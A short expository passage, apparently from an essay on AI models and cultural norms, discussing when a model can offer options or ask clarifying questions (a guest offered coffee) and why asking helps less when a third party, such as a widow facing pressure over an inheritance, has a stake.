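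Saparina and Lapata tested their method on reading comprehension and database queries, not on advice about customs. The coffee request is also a different kind of problem, because the guest's words are clear and only her priorities are unknown. A model could still use the same format, suggesting that she accept a small cup if she mainly wants to please the host, or ask for water if she mainly wants to sleep. To offer these options, it needs enough general knowledge about people to know that sleep and the host's feelings might both matter, but it doesn't need to know how Brazilians rank the two.

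Asking works less well when someone outside the conversation has a stake in the answer. In two of PACT's three configurations, the two people want different things, and the model may be talking to only one of them. The problem is worse when the norm is harmful. If a man asks how to persuade his brother's widow to give up her inheritance, his wishes are already clear, and asking about them again would not help her.
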